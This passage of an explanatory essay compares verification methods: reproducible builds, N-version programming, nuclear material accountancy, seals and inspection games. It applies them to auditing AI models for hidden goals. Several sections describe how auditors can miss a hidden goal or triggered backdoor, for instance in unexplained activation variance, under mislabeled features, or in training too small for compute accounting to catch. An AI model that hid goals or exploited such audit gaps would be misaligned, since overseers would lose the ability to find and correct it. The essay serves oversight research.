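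Volunteers rebuild the packages that Debian distributes, and *reproduce.debian.net* (Levsen, 2026) gives their results from May. For forky, the version in preparation, they reproduced 97.2 percent of the packages for ordinary 64-bit PCs and 98.3 percent of those that work on any processor. For trixie, the previous version, the figures were 95.6 and 91.7 percent. In a harder test that deliberately varies the build conditions, the Reproducible Builds project had reproduced 96.3 percent of forky's source packages for 64-bit PCs by October 2025.

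Most of the failures come from timestamps and file paths that end up in the binary, but Levsen warns that one of the rest could come from a backdoor. Debian's release team announced in May that Debian must ship reproducible packages (*bits from the release team*, Gevers, 2026). The team's software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce, and existing ones that stop being reproducible, unless the team grants an exception. Reproducible Builds (2026) describes how users can set up a Debian system to install only reproducible packages.

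These checks can expose a tampered build machine if other people rebuild the packages on their own machines. They do not expose a trusting-trust attack if every rebuilder uses the same corrupted compiler, because the rebuilders will all get the same corrupted binary. They also can't detect malicious source code. Jia Tan published the XZ Utils backdoor as part of the source release, so independent builders could have reproduced it perfectly.

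Another way to limit the attack is to reduce the number of binaries that people must take on trust. Each compiler needs an earlier compiler to build it, and the chain starts with a *seed*, a binary that nobody built from source. If the seed is small enough, a person can read it, and everything after it comes from readable source. The operating system GNU Guix uses GNU Mes, a small C compiler, for this purpose. Wheeler quotes the Mes developers as saying that version 0.22 again helped halve the size of Guix's unreadable seeds. A newer project, which Laurent Huberdeau described in January 2026, builds a reproducible set of C tools starting from the Unix shell.

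Developers have also tested GNU Mes with DDC. They built it on three Linux systems with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc, and got the same binary every time. Wheeler considers this valuable but limited, because three of the builds used GCC and the systems shared many components. An attack inserted into GCC long ago could be present in all three versions.

### Programs that fail together

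DDC requires that two compilers do not contain the same hidden trap. Some safety engineers have relied on a much stronger assumption, that programs written separately fail independently. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

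Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published a full account in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

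The versions were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 percent of inputs. If version *i* fails with probability *p<sub>i</sub>* and failures are independent, the chance that no version fails on a given input is

*P*<sub>0</sub> = (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − *p*<sub>27</sub>).

The chance that exactly one version fails, *P*<sub>1</sub>, is the sum of *P*<sub>0</sub>*p<sub>i</sub>*/(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*) over all versions, so the chance that two or more fail is 1 − *P*<sub>0</sub> − *P*<sub>1</sub>. In a million tests, two or more versions should have failed together about 127 times, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment. They did so 1,255 times, about 100 standard deviations more than expected, and on two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

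The students were told not to discuss the work, and the shared faults appeared in versions from both universities. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lay on a line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees but forgot about 180 degrees. People tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places, even when they work alone.

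Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson's experiment had used casual programming, inadequate testing and too small a problem. They said that their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs had failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder tests. The newer UCLA experiment had counted identical faults, but they found no evidence that anyone had checked whether its programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when the faults are different. A NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics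 took part, had also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

The objection about size has some merit, since the programs were only a few hundred lines long, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other applications. Extra versions did reduce failures about 18-fold, from an average of about 700 in a million for single versions to about 40 for groups of three. But if the versions had failed independently, the groups would have failed only about once in a million.

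In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five agent systems and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these then failed together on 429 inputs in a million, compared with 115 expected. Many of these failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

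Voting still helped the AI programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68 percent of the possible groups never failed. But this threefold reduction in failures was much smaller than the one the students' programs achieved.

Using a different programming language seems to have added almost no variety. The Shape of Code counted the inputs that made two or more programs fail in each language and found 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. At least 416 of the 429 inputs must therefore have done so in all three languages.

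Wheeler argues that none of this undermines DDC, because two programmers can easily misread the same paragraph but won't both write the same self-copying attack by accident. DDC could miss an ordinary bug that both compilers share, but it is meant to find deliberate attacks.

### When two model auditors agree

A match in diverse double-compiling is strong evidence because it is hard to produce by accident. Agreement between two model auditors who both find nothing is weaker evidence, because almost any failed search gives that result, whether the tool was too weak or the auditor asked the wrong questions.

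Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and two auditors each miss 20 percent of such goals and never raise false alarms. One negative finding lowers the chance to 2.2 percent. As with the chemical laboratories, a second negative finding adds less information the more the auditors tend to miss the same goals.

| Of the goals that the first auditor misses, the second also misses | Chance of a hidden goal after two negative findings |
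|---|---|
| 20% (independent misses) | 0.44% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 2.2% |

AI auditors have many ways to miss the same things. In AuditBench, one Claude model ran the search, and another had written the sample conversations for half the target models. The tools also used language models. Sheshadri and colleagues had one score whether the readings from the sparse autoencoder fitted a common theme, and their tool discarded readings that scored too low. This removes noise, but if a hidden goal appears as a mixture in which the scoring model finds no common theme, no auditor using that filter will see it.

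Using auditors from different companies should help, but probably less than one would hope, because the coding agents' failures overlapped across agent systems as well as languages. The judge that scores the audits may also share the auditor's errors. If both come from the same model family, the judge might find the auditor's reports more convincing than they deserve. Researchers could test for this by giving judges from several families the same mixture of correct and incorrect reports.

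Descriptions of activations need a similar check, because a fluent description can be wrong. Sheshadri and colleagues asked their describing model five times about each position in a text. Repeating the question can expose details that the model invents at random, since these will vary between answers. But if the model misreads an activation the same way every time, the five answers will agree and still be wrong. The describing models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built have a related weakness, because the two copies that train together could come to use words in a way that a human reader would misunderstand.

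A second set of descriptions from an unrelated model could expose such errors, but the two sets would never match word for word, so a person or a third model would have to decide whether they meant the same thing. Harmless differences would be common, as they were in Wheeler's trials, but their causes would be much harder to trace.

It is more practical to measure how often two auditors miss the same things. Researchers can run both on the same planted behaviours and compare the number that both miss with the number expected if their misses were independent, as Knight and Leveson did with programs. If each auditor misses 40 percent of 56 behaviours, the expected number is about 9, or 16 percent. If both miss 18, the rate is 32 percent. The tests should cover the whole audit, not just the tools, because the agent in AuditBench sometimes overlooked evidence that a tool had found.

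Agreement on a positive finding can be much stronger evidence. If two auditors with different tools both report that a model secretly favours a particular supplier, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence, because they could have named thousands of other goals. The agreement is weaker evidence if both had the same list of suspicions or if the goal is common, such as flattering users. Even a specific match doesn't rule out a second goal that both auditors missed.

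The closest equivalent to comparing binaries would be to retrain a model from the declared data and code and compare the weights. This would be expensive, and developers would have to make training repeatable, which is difficult because the order in which chips add numbers can change the rounding. A match would be good evidence that nobody had used undeclared data or altered the weights afterwards. But nobody can yet read a training set and list the goals a model will learn from it, the way a programmer can read a compiler's source to learn what the compiler does.

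## Nuclear material accountancy and measurement error

Two measurements of several tonnes of plutonium almost never agree to the gram, unlike two builds of a compiler, which can match in every bit. Nuclear inspectors therefore have to decide how large a difference to accept before they suspect that somebody has taken material for a bomb.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), based in Vienna, checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. These checks, called *safeguards*, start with bookkeeping. A plant's operator measures everything that enters or leaves a defined area and takes stock of the contents, usually once a year. In its *Safeguards Glossary*, IAEA (2022) defines *material unaccounted for* (MUF) as the stock in the books minus the stock that the operator finds:

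MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Receipts include material produced on site, and shipments include measured waste. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 7,500 kg and ships 7,400 kg, its books show 600 kg. If the operator finds 560 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 40 kg. If the operator finds more than 600 kg, the MUF is negative.

When the material comes in countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the MUF should be zero, and any other figure needs an explanation. Plants that handle liquids and powders rarely get zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis has some error and material sticks to pipes, filters and equipment walls. This *hold-up* is difficult to measure, and some of it comes out only when workers dismantle the plant. A positive MUF is therefore weak evidence of theft. A MUF of zero doesn't exclude theft,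 since a measurement error in the other direction can cancel a real loss.

### From measurement error to an alarm

To judge a MUF, the operator and the IAEA estimate its standard deviation, σ, by combining the errors of all the measurements behind it. *Random* errors differ from one measurement to the next and partly cancel out. *Systematic* errors, such as those from a badly calibrated scale, shift every measurement in the same direction, so weighing more batches on the same scale does not average them out.

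The IAEA's glossary lists the error the agency expects for each kind of facility. It is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel and 1 percent for *reprocessing*, which dissolves used reactor fuel and separates out the plutonium. It is 4 percent for stores of scrap and 25 percent for stores of waste. These values date from the 1970s.

If nothing is missing, the MUF should follow a bell curve centred on zero. An alarm set at 1.645σ then goes off by chance 5 percent of the time. A loss of that size moves the centre of the curve to the threshold, so it sets off the alarm only half the time. A loss must be another 1.645σ larger, or 3.29σ in all, to be detected 95 percent of the time.

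How small σ must be depends on the amount of material that would matter if it went missing. The IAEA uses the *significant quantity*, the approximate amount for which the possibility of making a nuclear bomb cannot be ruled out. It also estimates the *conversion time*, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb parts if it had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
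|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| The same in fresh fuel, pure compounds or scrap | Same | 1–3 weeks |
| The same in used reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months |
| Uranium with less than 20 percent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces the IAEA's detection goals to an advisory group that proposed them in 1977 as provisional guidelines. For separated plutonium, the goal was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month. Cochran objects that a month is longer than the conversion time, and that even an alarm within days would leave diplomats too little time to act. He also argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, which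 would require inspectors to detect the loss of about one kilogram of plutonium.

### The Rokkasho calculation

In 1990 Marvin Miller, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, calculated what accountancy could detect at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant planned in northern Japan. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes his calculation. The plant was to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. With a measurement error of 1 percent, the standard deviation, σ, is about 75 kg. The alarm threshold is then 123 kg, and a loss must reach about 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, to have a 95 percent chance of triggering the alarm.

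If 8 kg is missing, there is about a 6 percent chance that measurement error will add the 115 kg or more needed to trigger an alarm. An error of 115 kg is 1.54 standard deviations.

| Plutonium missing after a year | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 8 kg | 6% |
| 40 kg | 13% |
| 80 kg | 28% |
| 123 kg | 50% |
| 246 kg | 95% |

A year without an alarm is thus very weak evidence that nobody has taken 8 kg. By the formula for the value of a negative finding, it would lower an estimated 10 percent probability of diversion to 9.9 percent.

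Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. An alarm set at 8 kg would catch half of all 8 kg losses, but it would also go off in 46 percent of years in which nothing was missing. To catch 95 percent of those losses, the IAEA would have to raise the alarm even when the operator measured 115 kg more material than its records showed, and 94 percent of years with no loss would produce a false alarm. Lyman argues that after the attacks of September 2001 the world should accept more false alarms, as it does at airports. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, warn that operators who get too many false alarms may ignore them or switch off the system.

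For a time the IAEA used a weaker goal, based on the loss that accountancy could be expected to detect at a given plant. Kuperman and colleagues complain that the agency had lowered its standard to fit its instruments. By 1991 the weaker goal had disappeared from the IAEA's criteria. Lyman allows that its removal may have been an attempt to tighten standards, but suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number. An auditor of AI models could make the same mistake by calling a model clean because it passed the best available test, when that test rarely finds anything.

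Lyman works for the Union of Concerned Scientists and opposes reprocessing, but IAEA staff accept the arithmetic. *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards* (Bonner, Burr and colleagues, 2017), written mostly by people who worked at the agency, states that σ must be below about 2.4 kg to meet the 8 kg goal and that large plants cannot achieve this. Rokkasho would need a measurement error below about 0.03 percent. A plant with about a tenth of Rokkasho's plutonium and half its percentage error would still have a σ of 4 kg and would miss an 8 kg loss about a third of the time.

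The figures have improved little since 1990. Kuperman and colleagues quote Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's Rokkasho project, as saying in 2006 that even an error of 0.7 to 0.8 percent would leave the plant far from the goal. At 0.7 percent, the chance of detecting an 8 kg loss would rise from 6 percent to 7 percent. The agency's 2022 glossary still gives 1 percent as the expected error for plutonium reprocessing.

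### Missing plutonium at real plants

Japan's plutonium fuel plant at Tokai opened in 1988 and soon had trouble with powder sticking inside its gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle plutonium. The operator, PNC, and the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States built a system to measure this hold-up from outside the gloveboxes, with an error of about 15 percent. By 1994 the material unaccounted for (MUF) had reached about 69 kg. PNC attributed it to hold-up and was probably right. But 15 percent of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so even if hold-up accounted for all of it, the measurements could not exclude the loss of a significant quantity.

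The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes, remove the plutonium and analyse it chemically. PNC refused until a campaign group in Washington made the discrepancy public. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg. Ten kilograms is still more than one significant quantity, and the announcement came more than two years after the disclosure, while the detection goal was one month.

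Estimates of hold-up can be badly wrong. When a French fuel plant at Cadarache closed in 2004, its operator expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in the gloveboxes. Kuperman and colleagues report that workers dismantling the plant had collected 22 kg by 2009 and that the final figure might reach 39 kg. The accounts had not shown where the extra plutonium was, although nobody had stolen it.

The reprocessing plant at Tokai had a different kind of discrepancy, a *shipper/receiver difference*, which is the amount the sender declares minus the amount the receiver measures. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than reactor operators had declared. The gap was nearly 3 percent of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed. The declared figure was an estimate, because operators cannot weigh the plutonium inside used fuel.

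A few months later Japan said that 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg had stayed in the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. This left 59 kg unexplained. Lyman doubts these figures because plutonium in waste and empty tubes is hard to measure and nobody knew the exact starting composition. The unexplained 59 kg is a little under 1 percent of the total, about what the expected error for one balance would allow. But random errors should largely have cancelled over 25 years, so a gap of that size suggests a systematic error or a real loss.

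The clearest test came by accident at THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in north-west England. A pipe there had been leaking for months when an audit in February 2005 showed 29.6 kg of plutonium as material unaccounted for (MUF) at Sellafield. The operator, BNFL, replied that the figure did not mean any material had left its plants and that THORP's accounting methods were "the most advanced in the world". By the time BNFL announced the leak in May, 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel containing some 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium had escaped from the pipe.

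BNFL's safeguards staff noticed the first warning, an odd shipper/receiver difference, in March, about eight months after the leak began. It took another month to confirm the leak. Accountancy still did better than the plant's safety instruments, several of which were not working. The leak was in a pipe that fed one of the tanks where the plant first measured its plutonium, so the missing solution never entered the plant's own balance, and only the comparison with the senders' estimates could reveal the loss.

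BNFL's review said that the accounts were meant for overall balances and were not designed to follow material from day to day. Four years earlier, BNFL and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, had told an IAEA symposium that a system for roughly this kind of daily tracking was "fully operational" at THORP. Lyman calls that claim a bluff. Euratom had access to the plant's data and ran its own statistical tests, but Lyman found no sign that it had noticed the leak any sooner. The loss was nearly 24 times the significant quantity, and nobody at THORP was trying to hide it. A thief who took less and falsified the records would have been harder to detect.

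### Closing the books more often

The measurement error grows with the amount of material in the balance, so one remedy is to calculate the balance more often. About 144 kg of plutonium would pass through Rokkasho in a week. A one percent error would be about 1.4 kg, so a sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. Miller made this point in 1990. However, emptying the equipment, measuring everything and reconciling the results takes about a week.

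In *near-real-time accountancy*, operators estimate the material inside the equipment while the plant runs. Kuperman and colleagues cite a total error of 6 percent for one such system at Rokkasho. If the equipment held 100 kg of plutonium, the error would be 6 kg, not much less than a significant quantity.

Frequent balances are also less useful against a patient thief. Someone who took 8 kg over a year would remove about 150 grams a week, roughly a tenth of the weekly error. A study showed that one annual balance is more likely than twelve monthly ones to reveal a loss spread in the way that is hardest to detect. Bonner and colleagues recall that before the study, in the 1980s, some people had expected monthly balances to be better at catching any loss.

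Analysts therefore keep a running score. In *Page's test*, they divide each period's MUF by its standard deviation, subtract a fixed allowance and add the result to the score, which never falls below zero. An alarm is triggered when the score passes a threshold. A small allowance works better for detecting slow losses and a large one for sudden losses, so analysts can run both versions together.

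Bonner and colleagues tested this on simulated plants with a small loss spread evenly over twelve months. In one plant, comparing each month's MUF with a threshold detected the loss 7 percent of the time, while using two running scores together detected it 74 percent of the time. In a second plant, where systematic errors made up more of the total, the monthly threshold detected the loss 7 percent of the time and the running scores 10 percent. The running scores helped much more when errors tended to cancel from month to month than when they repeated.

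### Seals, cameras and continuity of knowledge

A balance also depends on numbers that the operator supplies. The IAEA's glossary describes several ways to cheat. A diverter can take material, keep honest records and hope that the loss passes for measurement error. Someone with access to the records can overstate the plutonium in waste until the MUF looks normal. Or the diverter can empty a container and leave its recorded contents unchanged, so the MUF doesn't change. Inspectors can detect that only by checking the container, so they remeasure a random sample of items themselves.

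Inspectors cannot watch everything continuously. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the IAEA made more than 3,000 verifications that year at over 1,300 facilities and other locations, an average of little more than two each. Between visits, it uses seals and cameras to maintain *continuity of knowledge*, an unbroken record that previously measured material is still there and unaltered. If that record is broken, as it was for Iran's enriched uranium in 2025, the earlier measurements no longer show what is there now.

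A seal shows that someone has opened a container, but it doesn't prevent them from opening it. Some seals are single-use devices with unique markings. Others monitor a loop of optical fibre and record every opening in an encrypted log. An inspector has to examine the seal, the way it is attached and the container itself, because someone could remove material through a hole in the container and leave the seal intact. Where remeasuring would be difficult, the agency normally uses two independent methods, so that the record stays continuous if one fails.

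A broken seal doesn't prove theft, because a worker may have broken it by accident. Inspectors then measure the contents again and use that measurement to decide whether any material was taken. If the first measurement was wrong, the error remains even if the seal is intact.

At a reprocessing plant, seals can protect tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras can watch the pool where used fuel is stored. But much of the plant is a maze of pipes, valves and pumps that neither can cover, as Kuperman and colleagues point out, and the material there is also the hardest to measure.

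Rokkasho also shows the limits of what inspectors can do alone. Johnson and Ehinger (2010), in *Designing and Operating for Safeguards*, call its safeguards the most challenging that the IAEA had faced. The agency shares the plant's analytical laboratory with the operator, which saves money but creates an opportunity for tampering. The safeguards team said that its success depended most on full cooperation between the agency, the state and the operator. Lyman objects that safeguards matter most in countries that do not cooperate. Auditors of AI models are in a similar position when they work on a developer's computers with tools the developer has installed.

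### The part of an activation that nobody can explain

An auditor who uses a sparse autoencoder also ends up with a remainder, because the tool's dictionary never rebuilds an activation exactly:

activation = rebuilt activation + error.

Researchers can state the size of the error as a share of the activations' variance, a measure of how much the activations differ from one text to another, much as a MUF can be stated as a percentage of throughput. A MUF is informative because the operator calculates the closing stock from the books and separately measures what is in the storeroom, and because plutonium does not vanish, apart from a slow decay that physicists can calculate. The error, by contrast, is defined as whatever remains after the subtraction, so the equation always balances. Variance also does not measure the amount of goals in a model, and researchers have no independent record of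 how much variance a model without hidden goals should have.

The unexplained part is more like the scrap that accumulated at Tokai over decades of fuel research. The scrap contained an estimated 100 to 150 kg of plutonium, mostly too impure for the instruments to measure well. The IAEA knew where the scrap was but not exactly what was in it, and PNC eventually agreed to process it into a form that inspectors could analyse. Similarly, an auditor has the exact error for every activation but can't say what it represents.

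A hidden goal could easily fit in the variance that the dictionary leaves unexplained. If a model's activations have 4,000 dimensions, an average direction carries 1/4,000 of the variance, so an unexplained 10 percent has room for 400 average directions. A simple probe or steering vector uses only one direction, and one might be enough to represent whether the model should act on its goal.

Nuclear inspectors can say how much missing plutonium would matter because a bomb needs a minimum amount, but a goal in an AI model has no obvious minimum size. Reducing the unexplained share from 10 to 1 percent would be real progress in interpretability, but in this example the remaining 1 percent could still hold 40 average directions.

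The goal could also be in the explained part, under a mislabeled entry, or it might need a trigger that the auditor's texts lack. The IAEA faces a similar limit. A perfect balance at a declared plant shows that the declaration is correct but not that it is complete, because an undeclared second plant would not appear in the balance.

The remainder can still help an auditor decide where to look. If it is much larger on texts about one subject than on others, the dictionary is missing something in those texts. The auditor can also run the model with the rebuilt activations in place of the real ones. If a suspicious behaviour disappears, what the tool left out may have been helping to cause it. Like a high MUF, this would be a reason to investigate but would not prove wrongdoing.

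### Accounting for training compute

Computing power is easier to balance. A chip cannot work more than 24 hours a day, so a data centre with 10,000 chips has 24 million chip-hours to spend in 100 days. An auditor could subtract the declared training runs, other declared work and idle time, and ask about the rest. There is even a second figure to compare with the log, because a common estimate puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at about

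6 × number of parameters × number of word pieces in the training data.

If the error in this balance were 1 percent of the total, the same as for reprocessing plutonium, then by the 3.29σ rule an undeclared run that used 3.3 percent of the computing power would have a 95 percent chance of setting off the alarm. This could help detect whether a developer has secretly trained another large model on the same chips, but it would not reveal a run on chips that the developer had left off the list.

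Accounting for training compute to within 1 percent is too coarse to detect the training behind a hidden behaviour. In AuditBench, 6,000 sample conversations were enough to instil one. At 1,000 word pieces each, they would total 6 million. A developer that declares training on 10 trillion word pieces could hide more than 16,000 rounds of that size within a 1 percent error. If a goal arises on its own during declared training, it uses no extra computing power, so there would be no discrepancy to detect.

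### A seal for model weights

Continuity of knowledge applies to AI audits better than the material balance does. A hash of the weights can serve as the seal, but as with a sealed drum, the auditor has to check more than the seal. The hash should come from the machine that serves the model, and someone other than the developer should be able to compute it. The auditor also needs a record of the instructions, tools and filters around the model, because changing them can change the model's behaviour without changing the hash.

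Developers often retrain their models, and each update would break the seal for a legitimate reason. When a seal is broken, the IAEA's rule is to measure again. For a model, that means another audit, or at least a comparison of the weights before and after the update that is good enough to show what changed.

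## Detection probability and deterrence in weapons inspection

Inspectors who return to a store of nuclear material rarely remeasure everything. They measure a sample large enough to give them a chosen chance of finding a loss. In a 1980 article in its bulletin, the IAEA put that chance at 90 percent or higher in most cases, and most often at 95 percent. The agency had to choose the figure itself because its agreements with states do not name one. Its inspectors now commonly work at 20, 50 or 90 percent.

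If a search has a 20 percent chance of detecting a violation, finding nothing lowers a 10 percent suspicion only to 8.2 percent. But IAEA safeguards are meant to deter violations as well as detect them. The agency's glossary says they deter states "through the risk of early detection", while conceding that absolute assurance is impossible. Even a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter a government.

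### How many items to check

Suppose that a store holds *N* containers, that a state has secretly emptied *d* of them, and that inspectors open *n* at random. Each emptied container escapes the sample with probability 1 − *n*/*N*, so all of them escape with probability of roughly (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. If the inspectors are willing to accept a miss rate of *b*, they set this equal to *b* and solve for *n*:

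*n* = *N*(1 − *b*<sup>1/*d*</sup>), rounded up.

For a store of 200 containers, the IAEA's three levels give these sample sizes:

| Containers emptied | Checks for a 20% chance | For a 50% chance | For a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 180 |
| 2 | 22 | 59 | 137 |
| 10 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| 20 | 3 | 7 | 22 |

The inspectors calculate *d* from the amount of material that would matter. If each container holds 0.8 kg of plutonium, a state that wants 8 kg, one significant quantity, must empty at least 10, and 42 checks give a 90 percent chance of detection. If each container holds 8 kg, the state needs to empty only one, and the inspectors have to open 180 for the same chance, so sampling saves almost no work when there is a single hidden flaw.

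The state could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. A sample of 5 would then have a 90 percent chance of including at least one of them, but the inspectors would need an instrument precise enough to detect the missing tenth. They therefore divide the sample between quick checks for empty containers and slower measurements for small losses. Imperfect instruments reduce the chance of detection. If an instrument detects only 80 percent of the falsified containers it measures, the 42 checks reveal the loss about 84 percent of the time, and the 180 checks for a single container reveal it only 72 percent of the time.

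A hidden goal that affects many of an AI model's answers is like the 10 emptied containers, because a moderate sample of answers should include some that it affected. A backdoor that one phrase triggers is like the single container, but in a store far too large to search.

### When cheating stops paying

Mathematicians have studied the other purpose, deterrence, since the 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned the first serious work on *inspection games*. In the simplest one, a state that cheats gains *g* if nobody notices and loses *L* if the inspectors catch it. A state that obeys gains and loses nothing. If the detection probability is *p*, cheating brings an average of

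(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*,

which is negative when *p* is greater than *g*/(*g* + *L*). If the loss is four times the gain, any detection probability above 20 percent makes cheating a bad bet. At 90 percent, cheating pays only if the gain is more than nine times the loss.

In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Rudolf Avenhaus (2004) applied similar reasoning to ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A passenger without a ticket saves the fare but risks the fine, so checks should deter fare dodging if the chance of a check is greater than the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60 euros, that means checking more than one trip in 20. Munich's rate of checks was about right by this rule. The theory also predicted that the fines would just cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks one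 reason is that habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors in time. If so, their risk of being caught was lower than the rate of checks suggests.

False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honest states too. If an honest state loses *F* from a false alarm, which happens with probability *f*, the detection probability must exceed (*g* + *fF*)/(*g* + *L*) to deter cheating. If the loss *L* is four times the gain *g*, and a false alarm does as much damage as a true one, a false alarm rate of 5 percent raises the threshold from 20 to 24 percent. The effect is much larger when detection is poor. By Miller's figures, accountancy at the Rokkasho reprocessing plant had a 6 percent chance of raising the alarm if 8 kg was missing, and a 5 percent chance if nothing was. For accountancy alone to deter that theft, the loss would have to be about 94 times the gain, compared with about 16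 times if there were no false alarms.

### Announcing the odds and hiding the date

Deterrence is hard to sustain when inspectors decide each year whether to inspect. If everyone obeys, inspections cost money and produce only false alarms, so there is a good case for stopping them. Once they stop, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that an inspectorate can avoid this by credibly announcing its strategy and keeping to it. The state, knowing the odds, does best to obey. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this inspector leadership, and Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control and disarmament*, treat a scheme that induces legal behaviour as the ideal. An inspectorate will find it hard to make such a commitment if it has to ask for its budget again after every year without detected violations.

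The inspectorate should announce the odds of an inspection but not the date. Suppose a plant gets a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which finds any violation, and one extra inspection during the year. In one of Avenhaus's models, the state sees the inspectors come and can start cheating as soon as they leave. The extra visit is then best made in the middle of the year, and a violation that starts in January or just after the visit goes undetected for six months. In a second model, the state cannot tell whether the extra inspection has happened, as with some kinds of remote surveillance. The inspectorate should then pick the date at random from roughly the first seven and a half months, with later dates more likely, which reduces the expected time to detection to about 4.4 months.

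Those figures assume that the extra inspection never misses. If it misses half the time, they become 8 and 7.3 months, so surprise adds little to a poor inspection.

The IAEA carries out random, short-notice inspections at plants that make nuclear fuel. Operators file their data in an electronic "mailbox" almost as soon as they produce it, and inspectors compare the filings with what they find at the plant. An operator who wants to falsify an entry has to do so before learning whether anyone will check it. The agency can also inspect several plants at about the same time, in case a state moves the same material from one to another so that inspectors count it twice.

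### Weak penalties and patient cheaters

Inspectors do not control the size of the loss. According to *IAEA Safeguards: Implementation at Nuclear Fuel Cycle Facilities* (IAEA, 1985), the agency reports a suspected violation to its members and the United Nations, and they decide on a response. If a government expects little more than a protest, *L* is small. If the loss is only a quarter of the gain, the threshold rises to 80 percent. A government that believes a bomb would secure its survival may value it so highly that no realistic detection probability is enough to deter it.

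A cheater can also wait until the inspectors have no visits left. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) models an inspectorate with a fixed number of inspections to spread over a larger number of periods, where an inspection catches only a violation in the same period. Suppose the inspectorate has one inspection in 12 months, the state sees when it happens, and the state loses four times as much if caught as it gains if not. By von Stengel's formulas, the inspectorate should choose each of the first 11 months with a probability of 1 in 16, and the last month with a probability of 5 in 16. If it commits to these probabilities, the state does best to obey until the inspection has taken place and then cheat. The state gets this chance if the inspection falls in the first 11 months, which has a probability of 11 in 16, or 69 percent.

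The obvious remedy is to keep another inspection possible after each visit. If every month carried an independent chance of inspection of just over 20 percent, a state would gain nothing by waiting, but the inspectorate would have to pay for about two and a half inspections a year on average instead of one.

It is harder to say whether any of this deters real governments. *Timely inspection and deterrence (2001)* defines a violation as deterred if the state can expect less from cheating than from obeying, but nobody outside a government knows what it expects. The IAEA calls the level of deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable" in its glossary, though it assumes that better detection increases deterrence. In 1985 the agency wrote that deterrence matters in "very few cases, if any", since states accept safeguards of their own accord. If that is right, decades of compliance are poor evidence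 that inspections caused it.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement and finds that the strongest verification system of each kind had no known major failure. These systems detected every known attempt at a serious violation, but there were at most a few. This record is encouraging, but even three detections in three attempts would be consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a detection probability as low as 37 percent, and the count would omit any attempt that nobody discovered. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. The IAEA's older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, which no method of sampling from a declared list can detect.

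### Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

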